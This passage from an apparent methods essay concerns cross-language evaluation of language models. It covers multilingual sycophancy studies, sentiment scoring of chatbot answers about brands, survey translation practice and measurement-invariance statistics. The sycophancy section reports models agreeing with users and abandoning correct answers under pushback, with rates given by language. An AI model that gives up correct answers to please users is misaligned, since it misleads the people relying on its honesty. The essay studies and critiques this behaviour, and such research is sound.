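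The English translation doesn't show whether a German answer used "du" or "Sie", which is a serious gap. The classifiers also can't detect a change from strong to weak sympathy, because the researchers merged the two levels. Translation can also create a difference in tone. The German "Das tut mir leid für dich" is simply kind, but "I feel sorry for you" can sound condescending in English.

The score also doesn't show which way answers differ. A German answer counts as inconsistent whether it is colder or warmer than the English one, so a company couldn't tell from a low score whether its German customers get too little empathy.

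### Does a model agree more in some languages?

A friendly tone can make answers less honest. Sycophancy, when a model agrees with users or flatters them instead of giving its best answer, is common in advice. *ELEPHANT* (2026) tested 11 models and found that they protected the user's face (their public image) 45 percentage points more than people did. When given a moral conflict from each side, the models told both parties that they weren't wrong in 48 percent of cases.

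Researchers have offered two explanations for why sycophancy might vary between languages. Models may agree with users more in languages with less training text and less safety training, in which case German should be close to English. Or models may pick up the habits of a language's speakers, in which case two languages with plenty of data could still differ a lot.

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, argue that training data explains the differences between languages. They tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages, with 188,100 test cases per model. Each case contains a user's opinion and two prewritten replies, one that agrees and one that objects or refuses. The researchers compare the average probability that the model assigns to the tokens in each reply, so the models don't write any answers themselves.

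The models favoured the agreeing reply in 20.5 to 37.3 percent of cases in the 19 languages with the most data, including German, and in 35.2 to 57.2 percent of cases in the five languages with the least data, such as Khmer and Lao. The increase was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones.

But a model that understood neither reply and chose at random would score 50 percent, and in the group with the least data, three of the six models scored between 55 and 58. Much of the increase may therefore come from models failing to understand the replies rather than from flattery. Chance can't explain why several models passed 70 percent on dangerous topics in languages like Khmer and Lao, but repeated wording might. In the paper's English examples, the agreeing reply repeats more of the user's words than the objection does, and a model can assign high probability to repeated words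 without understanding them.

Shah and colleagues attribute the effect partly to tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, because they break words in rarer languages into many pieces. Those languages also have little training data, so a correlation can't separate the two causes. The paper's regression doesn't resolve this either. It sorts 38 languages into 10 language families and 18 scripts, and with so many categories it would explain a large share of the variation even if neither family nor script mattered.

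In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) asked three models multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese, then objected to the answers, for example by claiming that most people disagree. To separate agreeing with the user from not knowing the answer, they counted a case as true sycophancy only if the model was right at first and then changed its answer.

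On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen 2.5 7B abandoned 64 percent of its correct answers in English but only 10 percent in Japanese. On exam questions, the figures were 63 and 25 percent. Japanese was its least accurate language in both sets, so this pattern is the opposite of what the training-data explanation predicts. Pokharel and Agrawal mention that Ranaldi and Pucci (2026) partly observed the same pattern in Qwen in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*.

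The pattern in Japanese seems specific to Qwen. If the objections merely sounded milder in Japanese, GPT-5.4 mini should also have given in less often, but with the same wording it gave in more often on exam questions in Japanese than in any other language (30 percent, compared with 25 percent in English). Across the languages, GPT-5.4 mini gave up 14 to 30 percent of its correct answers, and Llama 3.1 8B gave up 46 to 73 percent.

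Not every changed answer should be counted as sycophancy. When a model changed an initially wrong answer, the new answer was right in 40 to 45 percent of cases.

Telling the models to translate the question into English and reason in English reduced true sycophancy by 16 to 34 percentage points. Asking them to reason step by step, without mentioning English, worked almost as well. A German-language assistant that agrees with users too easily may therefore need to reason step by step before it answers, though not necessarily in English.

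The most striking numbers for the cultural explanation come from Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*. They presented 353 opinions on abortion, feminism, atheism and climate change to three older models. The table shows how many each model agreed with.

| Language | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
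|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 45% | 36% | 21% |
| Chinese | 18% | 43% | 8% |
| English | 18% | 11% | 3% |
| French | 18% | 43% | 12% |
| Portuguese | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Spanish | 25% | 35% | 4% |

Arabic prompts produced the most agreement in two of the three models. Some opinions, including ones against abortion and feminism, received agreement only in Arabic. Aldahlawi and colleagues think this reflects conservative views in the training texts. They also suggest that safety training may work less well outside English.

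Neither explanation fits Gemini's 35 percent in Spanish and 2 percent in Portuguese, because the two cultures are not that different and both languages have plenty of training text. The difference may come from the prompts. In the paper's sample, the English and Portuguese prompts end with the question "What is your stance on this?", but the Spanish prompt omits it. If other Spanish prompts also omit it, the models were not asked the same thing in each language.

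It is also doubtful that the test measures sycophancy. Every prompt attributes the opinion to "one of my friends", so a model that agrees isn't flattering the user directly. A model that endorses equal rights for men and women also adds to the sycophancy count, although it would presumably say the same to anyone. To detect sycophancy, the researchers would have to present the opposite opinion too and see whether the model agreed with both. GPT-4o classified the answers. People compared its labels with their own for only 50 English and 50 Arabic answers, and all of these matched.

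Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026), in *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, provide better evidence for a cultural influence. They found significant differences between regional variants of Spanish and of Portuguese. Tokenizers are unlikely to explain these differences, because the variants share a script and most of their vocabulary. However, models have probably seen more text from some countries than from others, which could also contribute. Each model family was also vulnerable on the same topics in every language.

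Some models in that study deferred more to a sophisticated tone than to a claim of expertise, which could affect any sycophancy test translated into German. If a translator renders "I don't think that's right" with "Sie" and formal vocabulary, the objection may be more convincing than the original, and the model would then seem more sycophantic in German.

None of this gives a sycophancy rate for German. Shah and colleagues include German only in an average of 19 languages, and the three studies with smaller sets of languages left it out. Since German has so much training text, there is no particular reason to expect models to agree with users much more in German than in English, and Qwen's results suggest that they could even agree less. Testing this would take German versions of 200 multiple-choice questions and four objections, plus a second German wording of each objection to check that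 the translation isn't responsible for any difference.

### Did chatbots criticise companies more in English?

Some businesses monitor what chatbots write about their brands, often with an automatic sentiment score. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows how such a score can mislead. The study uses 12,933 answers from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity services to questions about 20 brands that operate in Central and Eastern Europe. The questions were asked in March and April 2026, in English, Czech, Estonian, Hungarian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish and Slovak. A multilingual classifier labelled each answer negative, neutral or positive. Neutral answers scored 0, positive answers scored the classifier's confidence in the label, and negative answers scored that confidence with a minus sign.

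The classifier labelled 591 of the 1,620 English answers (36.48 percent) negative, compared with 77 of the 11,313 answers (0.68 percent) in the other seven languages combined.

Żatuchin also calculated how much of the variation in the scores goes with the language. A statistical model divides the total variance into parts for language, brand, provider, prompt and everything else:

share of language = variance between languages / total variance

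With all eight languages, this is 0.01099 / 0.04150 = 26.49 percent, compared with 1.46 percent for the brand. Without English, it is 0.00073 / 0.01449 = 5.07 percent. Leaving out any other language gives 26.8 to 28.0 percent, so the large figure depends on English alone.

Subtracting 5.07 from 26.49 doesn't give the share that English causes, because the two are percentages of different totals. For example, leaving out English cut the variance between brands by almost half, yet the brand's share rose from 1.46 to 2.23 percent because the total variance fell proportionally more.

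The classifier scored the chatbots' English answers about companies as harsher. Their tone may in fact be harsher, but the scores can't establish this because the classifier may work differently in English. Its developers trained it for sentiment on tweets in eight languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. English is the only one of these in the study. For Polish or Czech, the classifier has to apply what it learned from other languages, and it may default to "neutral" when its confidence is low. It labelled 1,603 of the 1,610 Czech answers neutral. Such a default would make the English answers look harsher even if every answer had the same tone.

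The default can't be the whole explanation, since the classifier labelled 214 Estonian answers positive even though its sentiment training included no Estonian tweets. Its English labels also look doubtful. It labelled only 11 of the 1,620 English answers positive, although some questions asked for a company's strengths.

Training on tweets also prepared the classifier poorly for this task. The chatbots' answers were often long and full of lists, and the classifier processed at most the first 2,000 characters. If an English answer mentioned a company's weaknesses within that limit and the Polish one mentioned them later, the scores would differ even though the full answers matched. The classifier also wasn't given the brand an answer was supposed to be about, so a sentence about a competitor's poor service could make it rate the whole answer as negative. Some questions named no brand.

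German wasn't one of the study's languages, but it was in the classifier's training data. If a company added German answers to this comparison, the classifier might be less likely to label them "neutral" than Polish answers, and the company could mistake this for harsher criticism in German.

To help find the cause, researchers could translate a few hundred English answers into Polish and as many Polish answers into English, then score them all again. If the negative labels disappeared from the English answers in Polish translation and appeared on the Polish answers in English translation, the classifier would be the likely cause, provided that bilingual readers had confirmed that the translations kept the tone. Żatuchin recommends having several people label a sample from every language without seeing the classifier's scores, and record criticism of the brand separately from other negative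 remarks. Nobody has done this for these answers, so it is still unknown whether the English ones were harsher.

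## Translating and reviewing a questionnaire or rubric

Many studies of language models use a single German version of their material, often unedited machine translation, so its wording may have caused the differences they find. Survey researchers have faced this problem for decades because they ask the same questions in dozens of countries. Their procedures also suit a questionnaire for a model or a rubric for a judge model, and much of the work comes before any statistical analysis.

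### Team translation

The usual recommendation is a procedure called TRAPD, short for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. In *Overview*, the main translation chapter of a set of guidelines for cross-cultural surveys, Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) describe these steps:

1. **Translation.** Two or more translators each translate the English text independently and note any doubts. An experienced team can split a long questionnaire instead, dealing out the questions like playing cards so that everyone gets some from each topic.
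2. **Review.** The translators meet a reviewer and people who know the study. Together they compare the drafts of every question, instruction and answer label, and usually change them.
3. **Adjudication.** One person settles the open points and approves a version for testing, preferably not on the day of the meeting.
4. **Pretesting.** People from the target population try out the questionnaire. The team revises it and the adjudicator approves it again.
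5. **Documentation.** At every step, the team records its drafts, problems and decisions.

The pretest can consist of interviews about the wording, a trial survey or both, according to *Documenting Survey Translation* (Behr et al., 2020).

Having two drafts makes it obvious that a sentence can be translated in more than one way. Discussing them aloud also helps expose words that people write but don't say. One translation of a European Social Survey question about "herbal remedies" used a word equivalent to "phytotherapy". An independent assessor rated it correct, but most people probably wouldn't have understood it. Mohler and colleagues also recommend checking that style and politeness stay consistent throughout. A German questionnaire split between two translators could easily fail that check if one used "Sie" and the other "du".

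Such clashes are easier to avoid if the translators know who will read the text. Behr (2023) recommends in lecture slides that the assignment describe the study, the audience and whether people will answer in person, by phone, on paper or online. In Behr's example, the audience is the Turkish-speaking population of Austria, aged 16 to 65, with all levels of education. For a German rubric, the assignment should also specify who wrote and who received the texts being judged, and that a judge model will apply the rubric.

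In 2016 Mohler and colleagues advised against machine translation unless people carefully reviewed the result. Machine translation has improved a great deal since then. Later experiments compared German translations of English survey questions. After team review, translations that started partly from edited machine output were hardly distinguishable in quality from those produced by people alone. A language model could therefore reasonably supply one of the drafts, as long as a team still reviews the translation.

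### The International Test Commission's guidelines

Besides the text that team translation produces, a test needs a construct that makes sense in the new language and evidence that its scores mean the same thing in both languages. The International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) cover the whole process in 18 guidelines. Three concern the conditions for starting, five concern developing the new version, and four concern confirming it with data. Administration, scoring and documentation have two each.

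Before translating a test, developers need the owner's permission and some reason to believe that the construct is similar enough in both populations. Politeness may not be. Even a perfect Persian translation of an English politeness rating form would have no item on ritual refusals, so it would miss much of what Iranians consider polite.

*International Test Commission guidelines for test adaptation* (Hernández et al., 2020) turns the Commission's guidelines into a checklist to make them easier to apply. It has 29 criteria, each with an "acceptable" and an "excellent" level. Twelve experts reviewed the checklist, and two pairs of reviewers tried it on two tests. By these standards, the machine-translated questionnaires that Xie and colleagues gave to six models were an early draft, because no German speakers had answered them.

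### One personality test in 39 versions

The BFI-2-XS is a good example of the full procedure. It measures the Big Five with only 15 items, three per trait. The OECD used it in its 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, which required 39 versions in 24 languages for 29 countries, as Rammstedt, Roemer and colleagues report in *Going Global*.

A central group handled the personality items because even a slight shift in meaning can affect the answers. National teams translated the rest of the survey. The central group first turned the short English phrases into full sentences. Translators also received notes on what certain expressions were meant to measure. For example, the note for "I am compassionate, have a soft heart" defined having a soft heart as being caring and compassionate, so a translator whose language associates a soft heart with weakness could express that meaning without mentioning the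 heart.

For 15 of the languages, the group revised an existing translation of the test or of a longer form. For the other nine, two professional translators worked independently, and a senior translator combined their drafts. Experts on the Big Five reviewed the result where possible.

The national teams could then request changes. Of the item changes made at this stage, 37 concerned grammatical gender, such as adding a feminine form, and 16 corrected the meaning. The existing French version of "I can be cold and uncaring" used words closer to "disdainful" and "contemptuous". The French team argued that people would be less willing to agree with those words, which would lower the average. It replaced them with words for "indifferent" and "insensitive".

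Nearly 30,000 people then took part in a trial, and statistical analysis identified items that behaved differently in one country. One was the Finnish version of "I tend to be quiet", which several professionals had already read without objecting. The Finnish team found that its wording, "I am usually quiet", was stronger than the English and changed it to "I am often quiet".

The German versions needed little work. A German translation already existed, and the central group changed three of the 30 items in the longer form. Germany, Austria and Switzerland each requested one more change before the trial and none after it. The German and Austrian versions are identical, and the Swiss version differs only in its answer options.

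Sharing a translation prevents needless differences between countries, but it also spreads mistakes. In 1985, a German mistranslation in an international survey made a question about taking part in demonstrations useless for comparisons. Mohler and colleagues note that Austria had adopted the German text, so its answers to that question couldn't be compared either.

Rammstedt and colleagues published all 39 versions, so researchers comparing a model's English and German personality scores don't need to translate these items again. They should still run their own checks, because the versions have not been fully validated.

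### What back-translation catches and misses

A cheaper check is to have a second translator put the German version back into English without seeing the original. Someone who doesn't read German can then compare the two English texts. Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give an example of each possible outcome:

| Original | Back-translation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
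| charities (e.g. fundraising, campaigning) | "election campaigning" | a real error found |
| "I have felt downhearted and depressed" | "I've felt low and depressed" | a real error missed |
| a club, society or association | "an association, a collective or a federation" | a false alarm |

The first translator had written "Wahlkampf", which means an election campaign. In the second case, the German word was "depressiv", which suggests clinical depression, while "deprimiert" or "niedergeschlagen" would describe a low mood. Both "depressiv" and "deprimiert" become "depressed" in English, so the comparison does not reveal the error.

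Back-translation can also miss changes in tone. Suppose a questionnaire begins, "You should answer every question." A literal translator writes "Sie sollen jede Frage beantworten", and a second translator turns this back into the same English sentence. But "Sie sollen" sounds like an order from a superior. The more usual "Bitte beantworten Sie alle Fragen" would look like a deviation because it translates back as "Please answer all questions". In *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*, Dept mentions that the difference between formal and informal address is lost, and adds that literal translations tend to pass the check but work badly as questions. The company Dept co-founded, which managed the BFI-2-XS translations, sells alternatives to back-translation, but the argument is easy to verify.

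Back-translators may also correct mistakes without meaning to. *BFI-10 German Items (Germany)*, from the German social science institute GESIS, lists ten Big Five statements, each meant to continue the word "Ich" (I). One is "zu Trägheit neigt", which makes the sentence roughly "I tends to be lazy". Another misspells the German for "artistic". A back-translator would probably write "I tend to be lazy" and "artistic", and both errors would remain in the German.

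Behr's *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017) examined the records of the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. Additional people who compared the same back-translations with the original didn't consistently find the same problems. Native speakers' checks of the actual translations showed that back-translation had found some real problems, but had also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many other problems.

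It is less clear whether the translation method affects the data. In *Cross-cultural adaption of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire*, Epstein, Osborne and colleagues (2015) produced four French versions of an English health questionnaire, using back-translation, an expert committee, both or neither. Fifteen bilingual people compared the versions with the original and ranked the committee's versions best, and the researchers concluded that back-translation had only a moderate impact. But when they randomly assigned the versions to 4,074 patients, the answers showed no significant differences between the four versions in how the items worked.

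The experiment therefore supports review by a committee if the aim is an accurate text, but it doesn't show that a committee produces better scores. The original items may have been so clear that any competent translation would have worked. Behr and Hanke expected team translation to help most where exact wording matters, as in personality items, and to make no difference for simple questions with experienced translators. Behr (2022) later published data from an English-German experiment, *Back translation vs. team translation approach*. The German version produced with back-translation had faults that were obvious on reading, though such faults don't necessarily change how people answer.

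Back-translation is a poor test of a rubric for warmth or politeness, but it can show an English-speaking author what a German reviewer is worried about. It can also filter out gross errors in a large set of prompts, which is how Won and Hu used it.

### Automated checks

Programs can check far more text than a team can read. Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) examined EU20, five English tests that DeepL translated into 20 European languages, in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*. The tests cover subjects such as school science, mathematics and common sense.

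The researchers began by comparing the structure of the files. The answer keys matched in every language, but 327 of the 10,042 items in the main part of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, had empty answer options in at least one language. The German version lacked 63 items. The researchers then repaired and completed the files. In a questionnaire, the same kind of check would find errors that a tired reader can easily overlook, such as a missing label or a scale printed in reverse order.

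Next, they scored the translations with xCOMET-XXL, a neural network that estimates translation quality from 0 to 1 and doesn't need a human reference translation. The German translations scored among the best of the 20 languages. The table shows median scores for the 2,378 exam questions available in all three German versions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| German version | Median score |
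|---|---|
| DeepL (EU20) | 0.96 |
| Google Translate, edited by people | 0.95 |
| ChatGPT | 0.94 |

DeepL's unedited text scored higher than the human-edited text in German and in all four other languages compared. The editors had started from another program's output, so this doesn't show that editing made the translations worse. But it does mean a score of 0.96 is no evidence that a German editor would accept the text unchanged. Scores also tended to fall as texts got longer. For German HellaSwag items, the rank correlation between length and score was about −0.75, so a low score may partly reflect length.

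Finally, three judge models marked individual errors, and an error counted if at least two models marked the same type. Across all languages, 72.6 percent of the items in ARC, the science test, were free of errors, compared with 19.3 percent in HellaSwag. Thellmann and colleagues recommend using both tools to find where human review is most needed, and here both identified HellaSwag.

The error categories are less suitable for judging tone. An error was "major" if it impaired the meaning and "minor" if the text remained generally understandable. Depending on the test, 74 to 88 percent of the accuracy errors were major, compared with at most 7.3 percent of the fluency and style errors. Addressing a bank customer as "du" doesn't make a sentence hard to understand, so a judge following these definitions would call it minor at most. A team reviewing a politeness rubric would have to give such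 errors much more weight. Thellmann and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't guarantee that a translation is culturally appropriate, and they didn't have people review the texts on a large scale. Exam questions contain few requests or apologies, so the good German scores are little evidence of how well DeepL handles those.

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Linguistically Compare Test Translations* (2026) used a different method, directly examining the emotional content of test items in 13 translations of two psychological measures. Programs estimated each item's emotional tone, sentiment, valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how exciting it is) and dominance (how much control it suggests). These qualities could vary greatly within a test and between tests.

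Such an analysis could show a team that one German item scores much more negatively than its English source and is worth rechecking. The difference might come from the program, which may rate German words differently from English ones. Matching scores wouldn't show that the translation is right either, because only readers who know the situation can judge whether the form of address fits.

### A rubric line in German

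English rating forms for tone contain many words that need a translator's note. *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, which Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed with 877 participants, has eight statements about a chatbot, including "Appeared excited to engage with A." The obvious German word for "excited" is "aufgeregt", which usually means nervous or agitated. If the translation used it, a German rater could disagree with the statement even when the chatbot was very enthusiastic.

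Suppose a shop's English rubric for a judge model that grades customer-service replies includes the line "The reply is warm without being familiar." The literal German translation is "Die Antwort ist warm, ohne familiär zu sein." Translating this back may well produce the original English, even though "familiär" mostly means "like a family" and German employers advertise a "familiäre Atmosphäre" as an attraction. A note to the translator should explain that "warm" means showing concern for the customer and "familiar" means behaving like a friend when you aren't one.

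With that note, two translators might produce these versions:

| Version | German | Closer English meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Die Antwort klingt herzlich, ohne distanzlos zu wirken. | The reply sounds cordial without seeming intrusive. |
| B | Die Antwort ist freundlich und wahrt eine angemessene Distanz. | The reply is friendly and keeps an appropriate distance. |

Both versions are good German, but they set different standards. "Herzlich" is stronger than "warm", and "distanzlos" is a serious reproach, so version A rules out only blatant overfamiliarity. Version B uses "freundlich", which is weaker (even a stern business letter ends "Mit freundlichen Grüßen"), and it rewards distance. "Hallo Frau Weber, kein Stress, das haben wir gleich!" (Hi Ms Weber, no stress, we'll have that sorted in a moment!) could pass A and fail B, while a correct but dry reply could do the opposite.

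At the review meeting, it helps to have a few real replies on the table and ask:

- Which replies would pass one version and fail the other, and how would an English-speaking rater judge them?
- Is "herzlich" too much to expect from a shop?
- Does the line reward distance, when the English only rules out familiarity?
- Would readers in Vienna and Zurich draw the line in the same place as readers in Hamburg?

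The team might settle on "Die Antwort ist herzlich, aber nicht kumpelhaft" (warm but not matey). It might also notice that the English line asks about two things at once, so a low score could mean that a reply was cold or that it was too familiar. Separate lines for warmth and familiarity, in both languages, would fix this.

None of these versions contains "du" or "Sie", but the solved examples in the prompt have to. If every good example uses "Sie" and every bad one "du", the judge may learn to grade the pronoun. The examples should therefore include the customer's message and separate the form of address from the verdict:

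| Customer | Reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Können **Sie** nachsehen, wo mein Paket ist? | Das tut mir leid. Ich sehe sofort nach, wo **Ihr** Paket ist. | meets the line |
| Können **Sie** nachsehen, wo mein Paket ist? | Ach, **Sie** Ärmste! Das kriegen wir zwei schon hin. | too familiar |
| Kannst **du** nachsehen, wo mein Paket ist? | Das tut mir leid. Ich sehe sofort nach, wo **dein** Paket ist. | meets the line |
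| Kannst **du** nachsehen, wo mein Paket ist? | **Dein** Paket ist unterwegs. | not warm |

Every customer asks where their parcel is. The two good replies contain an apology and a promise to check at once. The second reply means "Oh, you poor thing! The two of us will sort that out", which is too familiar despite the "Sie". The last one only states that the parcel is on its way. A fifth example could use "dein Paket" in reply to a customer who wrote "Sie". Whether that is too familiar depends on the shop, since some German companies address all their customers as "du", so the rubric has to specify the shop's policy.

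The answer labels need the same care. "Strongly agree" often becomes "stimme voll und ganz zu", which is closer to "agree completely" and may be harder to choose. The "moderately agree" in the sycophancy scale would sound half-hearted as "stimme mäßig zu", and "stimme eher zu" (rather agree) is more natural. GESIS instead uses labels that run from "trifft voll und ganz zu" (applies completely) to "trifft überhaupt nicht zu" (doesn't apply at all). These suit a rubric well because the judge decides whether a description fits a reply, not whether it agrees with an opinion. Mohler and colleagues cite a comparison of health surveys in China, Germany, Sweden and the United States in which inconsistent translations of the label "fair" changed the distribution of answers.

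A pretest can begin with a few German speakers who grade some replies and explain in their own words what each label means to them. For a larger test, the team can borrow the design that Schick, Behr and colleagues (2026) used in *Is there a Single Best Way ...*. They wrote four German versions of a five-point scale and randomly assigned people to four groups, each of which answered 15 items using one version. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups must come from the wording.

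Researchers should test the judge model the same way, by having it score the same German replies with each set of labels. If a stricter top label moves 15 of 100 replies from 5 to 4, the average falls by 0.15 points even though the replies are the same. A gap of that size between the English and German scores could come from the labels alone.

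## Statistical tests that two language versions measure the same thing

People with the same personality can answer an item differently in two languages even when reviewers have approved the translation, as happened with the Finnish "I am usually quiet". Psychologists therefore give both language versions to many people and test for measurement invariance, which means the answers depend on the trait in the same way in both languages.

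### Intercepts and loadings

The tests start from a simple model of a questionnaire item, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explain for computer scientists:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the answer we expect from someone whose trait is 0, normally the average person. The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The error covers everything else, such as a misread word.

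Suppose the English item "I talk a lot" has an intercept of 3.2 and a loading of 0.6. A translator turns it into "Ich rede ununterbrochen" (I talk non-stop). Fewer people would go that far, so the German intercept might be only 2.4. Someone with an extraversion of 1 would then answer about 3.8 in English and 3.0 in German, and everyone else would lose the same 0.8 points. If the loadings are equal, two groups' averages on the item differ by

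gap in averages = gap in intercepts + loading × gap in trait

Researchers observe only the gap in averages. They can't interpret it as a gap in extraversion unless the intercepts are equal or they know how much the intercepts differ.

Strictly defined, measurement invariance requires that people with the same trait give each possible answer with the same probability in both languages. In practice, researchers check it in steps:

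| Level | What has to be equal in both languages | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which items belong to which trait | the structure of the questionnaire |
| Metric | the loadings as well | how strongly the trait goes with other things, such as income |
| Scalar | the intercepts as well | average scores |

At each step, researchers force more values to be equal across languages and check whether the model fits the answers noticeably worse. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* (2026) did this for several scales in Turkish and English. Equal loadings lowered the CFI, a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, by at most 0.007, within the usual tolerance of 0.01. Equal intercepts lowered it by 0.023 to 0.061. The study could therefore compare correlations across the two groups, but comparisons of their averages need caution.

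The tolerance of 0.01 is a convention, and *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* (2025) notes that there is no consensus on the best measure or cut-off. If only a few items fail, researchers can let the intercepts of those items differ and keep the others equal. *An assessment tool for the international healthy eating report card* compared questionnaires for parents in four countries, and this approach worked for one of two scales.

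Good German versions of personality questionnaires exist for people. *Adapting the BFI-2 Around the World* (Rammstedt, Roemer and colleagues, 2024) tested the 60-item Big Five questionnaire in German, French, Polish, Spanish and Japanese on quota samples from each country, and found all five versions highly comparable with the English original. *The Berlin Multi-Facet Personality Inventory* (Rouco, Cengia and colleagues) developed a questionnaire in English and German and also tested the two versions for invariance. But a test on people doesn't show that the German items have the same intercepts as the English ones when a language model answers them. A model might reject "Ich rede ununterbrochen" ("I talk nonstop") more firmly than a person would, or rate it much like a milder statement.

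Survey researchers disagree about how strict these tests should be. The political scientist Christian Welzel considers strict invariance too demanding for comparisons between countries, while Meuleman and colleagues have argued that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, uses Welzel's index of emancipative values, which fails the invariance test across countries except for one part.

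The stricter view seems right for most of the German results so far, because a shift as small as the drop in optimism could come from a difference in one item's intercept. If a model scored two points lower on every item in German, a few bad translations would be much less likely to explain it.

### When a single item is harder to agree with

Differential item functioning means that an item gets different answers in two languages from respondents who have the same trait. The simplest model for detecting it applies to yes-or-no items:

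P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(trait − difficulty)))

P is the probability of a "yes". In a personality questionnaire, an item's difficulty is the level of the trait at which someone has an even chance of agreeing with it.

Suppose "I often talk to strangers" has a difficulty of 0, and the German version, "Ich spreche ständig fremde Leute an" (I'm constantly approaching strangers), has a difficulty of 1. For someone with a trait of 0.5, the probabilities are

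- English: 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62
- German: 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)) ≈ 0.38

So people who are equally sociable agree with the statement 62 percent of the time in English and 38 percent in German. The gap is smaller at the extremes. At a trait level of 3, the figures are 95 and 88 percent, so a bad translation can go unnoticed when a model says yes to nearly everything.

The formula contains only the difference between trait and difficulty, so making every German item harder by 1 would have the same effect on the answers as lowering every German respondent's trait by 1. Researchers therefore assume that some items, called anchor items, are equally difficult in both languages, and measure the other items against them.

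*The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of models' cultural knowledge, instead treats each question as equally difficult in every language and lets the model's ability vary. This makes ability directly comparable between languages, but wrong answers caused by a bad German translation count as a lack of knowledge.

Anchor items don't help when a problem affects all the items. If "stimme voll und ganz zu" is harder to choose than "strongly agree", it is harder to choose on the anchors too, and respondents answering in German will seem to have less of the trait. Only an experiment with different answer labels, like the one described earlier, could reveal this.

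### Do item properties survive translation?

The yes-or-no formula is the simplest model in item response theory, which estimates the properties of items and respondents together. A slightly larger model adds discrimination, or how sharply an item separates respondents with more of the trait from those with less:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (trait − difficulty)))

A third version also allows for lucky guesses.

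In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested whether translating a test changes these properties. They gave 102 models 250 school maths problems in 11 languages, and 103 models 400 general knowledge questions in seven languages. Both sets of languages include German. They estimated the properties separately for each language, then used Kendall's W to measure how closely the item rankings agreed across languages. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical.

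| | Maths, 11 languages | Knowledge, 7 languages (range over six subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.54 | 0.51–0.66 |
| Discrimination | 0.19 | 0.13–0.32 |
| Expected from random rankings | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Estimates of item difficulty agree moderately well between languages, but estimates of discrimination agree poorly, and in one subject no better than chance. Estimation error explains only part of this poor agreement. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves and estimated the maths items' discrimination from each half in the same language, the estimates correlated at 0.61 on average, compared with 0.10 between languages.

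Test developers who shorten a questionnaire often keep the items that discriminate best, but an item that discriminates well in English may be useless in German. Dhar and colleagues chose half of the knowledge questions using one language, then used them to rank new models in another. The ranking correlated at 0.88 with the full test when they chose questions by difficulty alone, but at 0.78 when they also used discrimination.

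They then looked for individual items whose difficulty had shifted, using the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors. Of the remaining knowledge questions, 25.3 percent had a significantly different difficulty in German than in English, compared with 21.0 percent in Spanish and 69.1 percent in Swahili. The average German shift, ignoring direction, was 1.33, enough to change a 50 percent chance of a correct answer to 21 or 79 percent. This average is probably an overestimate, because random error inflates an average that ignores direction.

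So the German test isn't uniformly harder or easier. About three quarters of the tested questions showed no significant shift, and researchers could retranslate or remove the rest. But good overall agreement doesn't rule out shifts in individual questions. Questions on science and medicine had more consistent difficulty ranks than those on other subjects, yet science and technology had the largest share of shifted questions (45.1 percent).

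All these items have right answers, so applying the results to personality or tone is an inference. Correctly translating a maths problem doesn't change its answer, but translating "warm" as "herzlich" changes the standard being applied. I expect items about tone to be less stable, but no one has tested this. The models were also small (fewer than 20 billion parameters), and the strongest models of late 2026 may be less sensitive to wording.

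Questionnaires provide a little evidence. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had models answer 68 items about work in the role of real Lithuanian employees. Between the Lithuanian and English versions, answers to an item shifted by 0.26 points on average and correlated at 0.889. As in the examples at the beginning, the order of the answers was more stable than their level. Without a test of invariance, we can't tell whether the shift comes from the items or from how models play a Lithuanian in each language.

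### Models are not a random sample of people

All these methods were made for large groups of independent respondents. Dhar and colleagues could use them because they had about 100 models, but most studies of personality or tone have fewer than ten.

Running the same model again doesn't solve this. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls it pseudoreplication to treat a model's repeated answers as if they came from different people. In an invented example, five models each complete a questionnaire 100 times in English and 100 times in German. Their average shifts from English to German are −0.6, −0.3, −0.2, 0 and +0.1, for an overall average of −0.2.

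If we treat the 500 questionnaires in each language as 500 people, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the difference is 0.4 × √(2/500) ≈ 0.025. The shift of −0.20 is eight times as large, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a difference. If we instead treat the five models as the sample, the standard error is about 0.12, and the 95 percent interval runs from −0.54 to +0.14. Because that interval includes zero, the data don't establish that models in general score lower in German.

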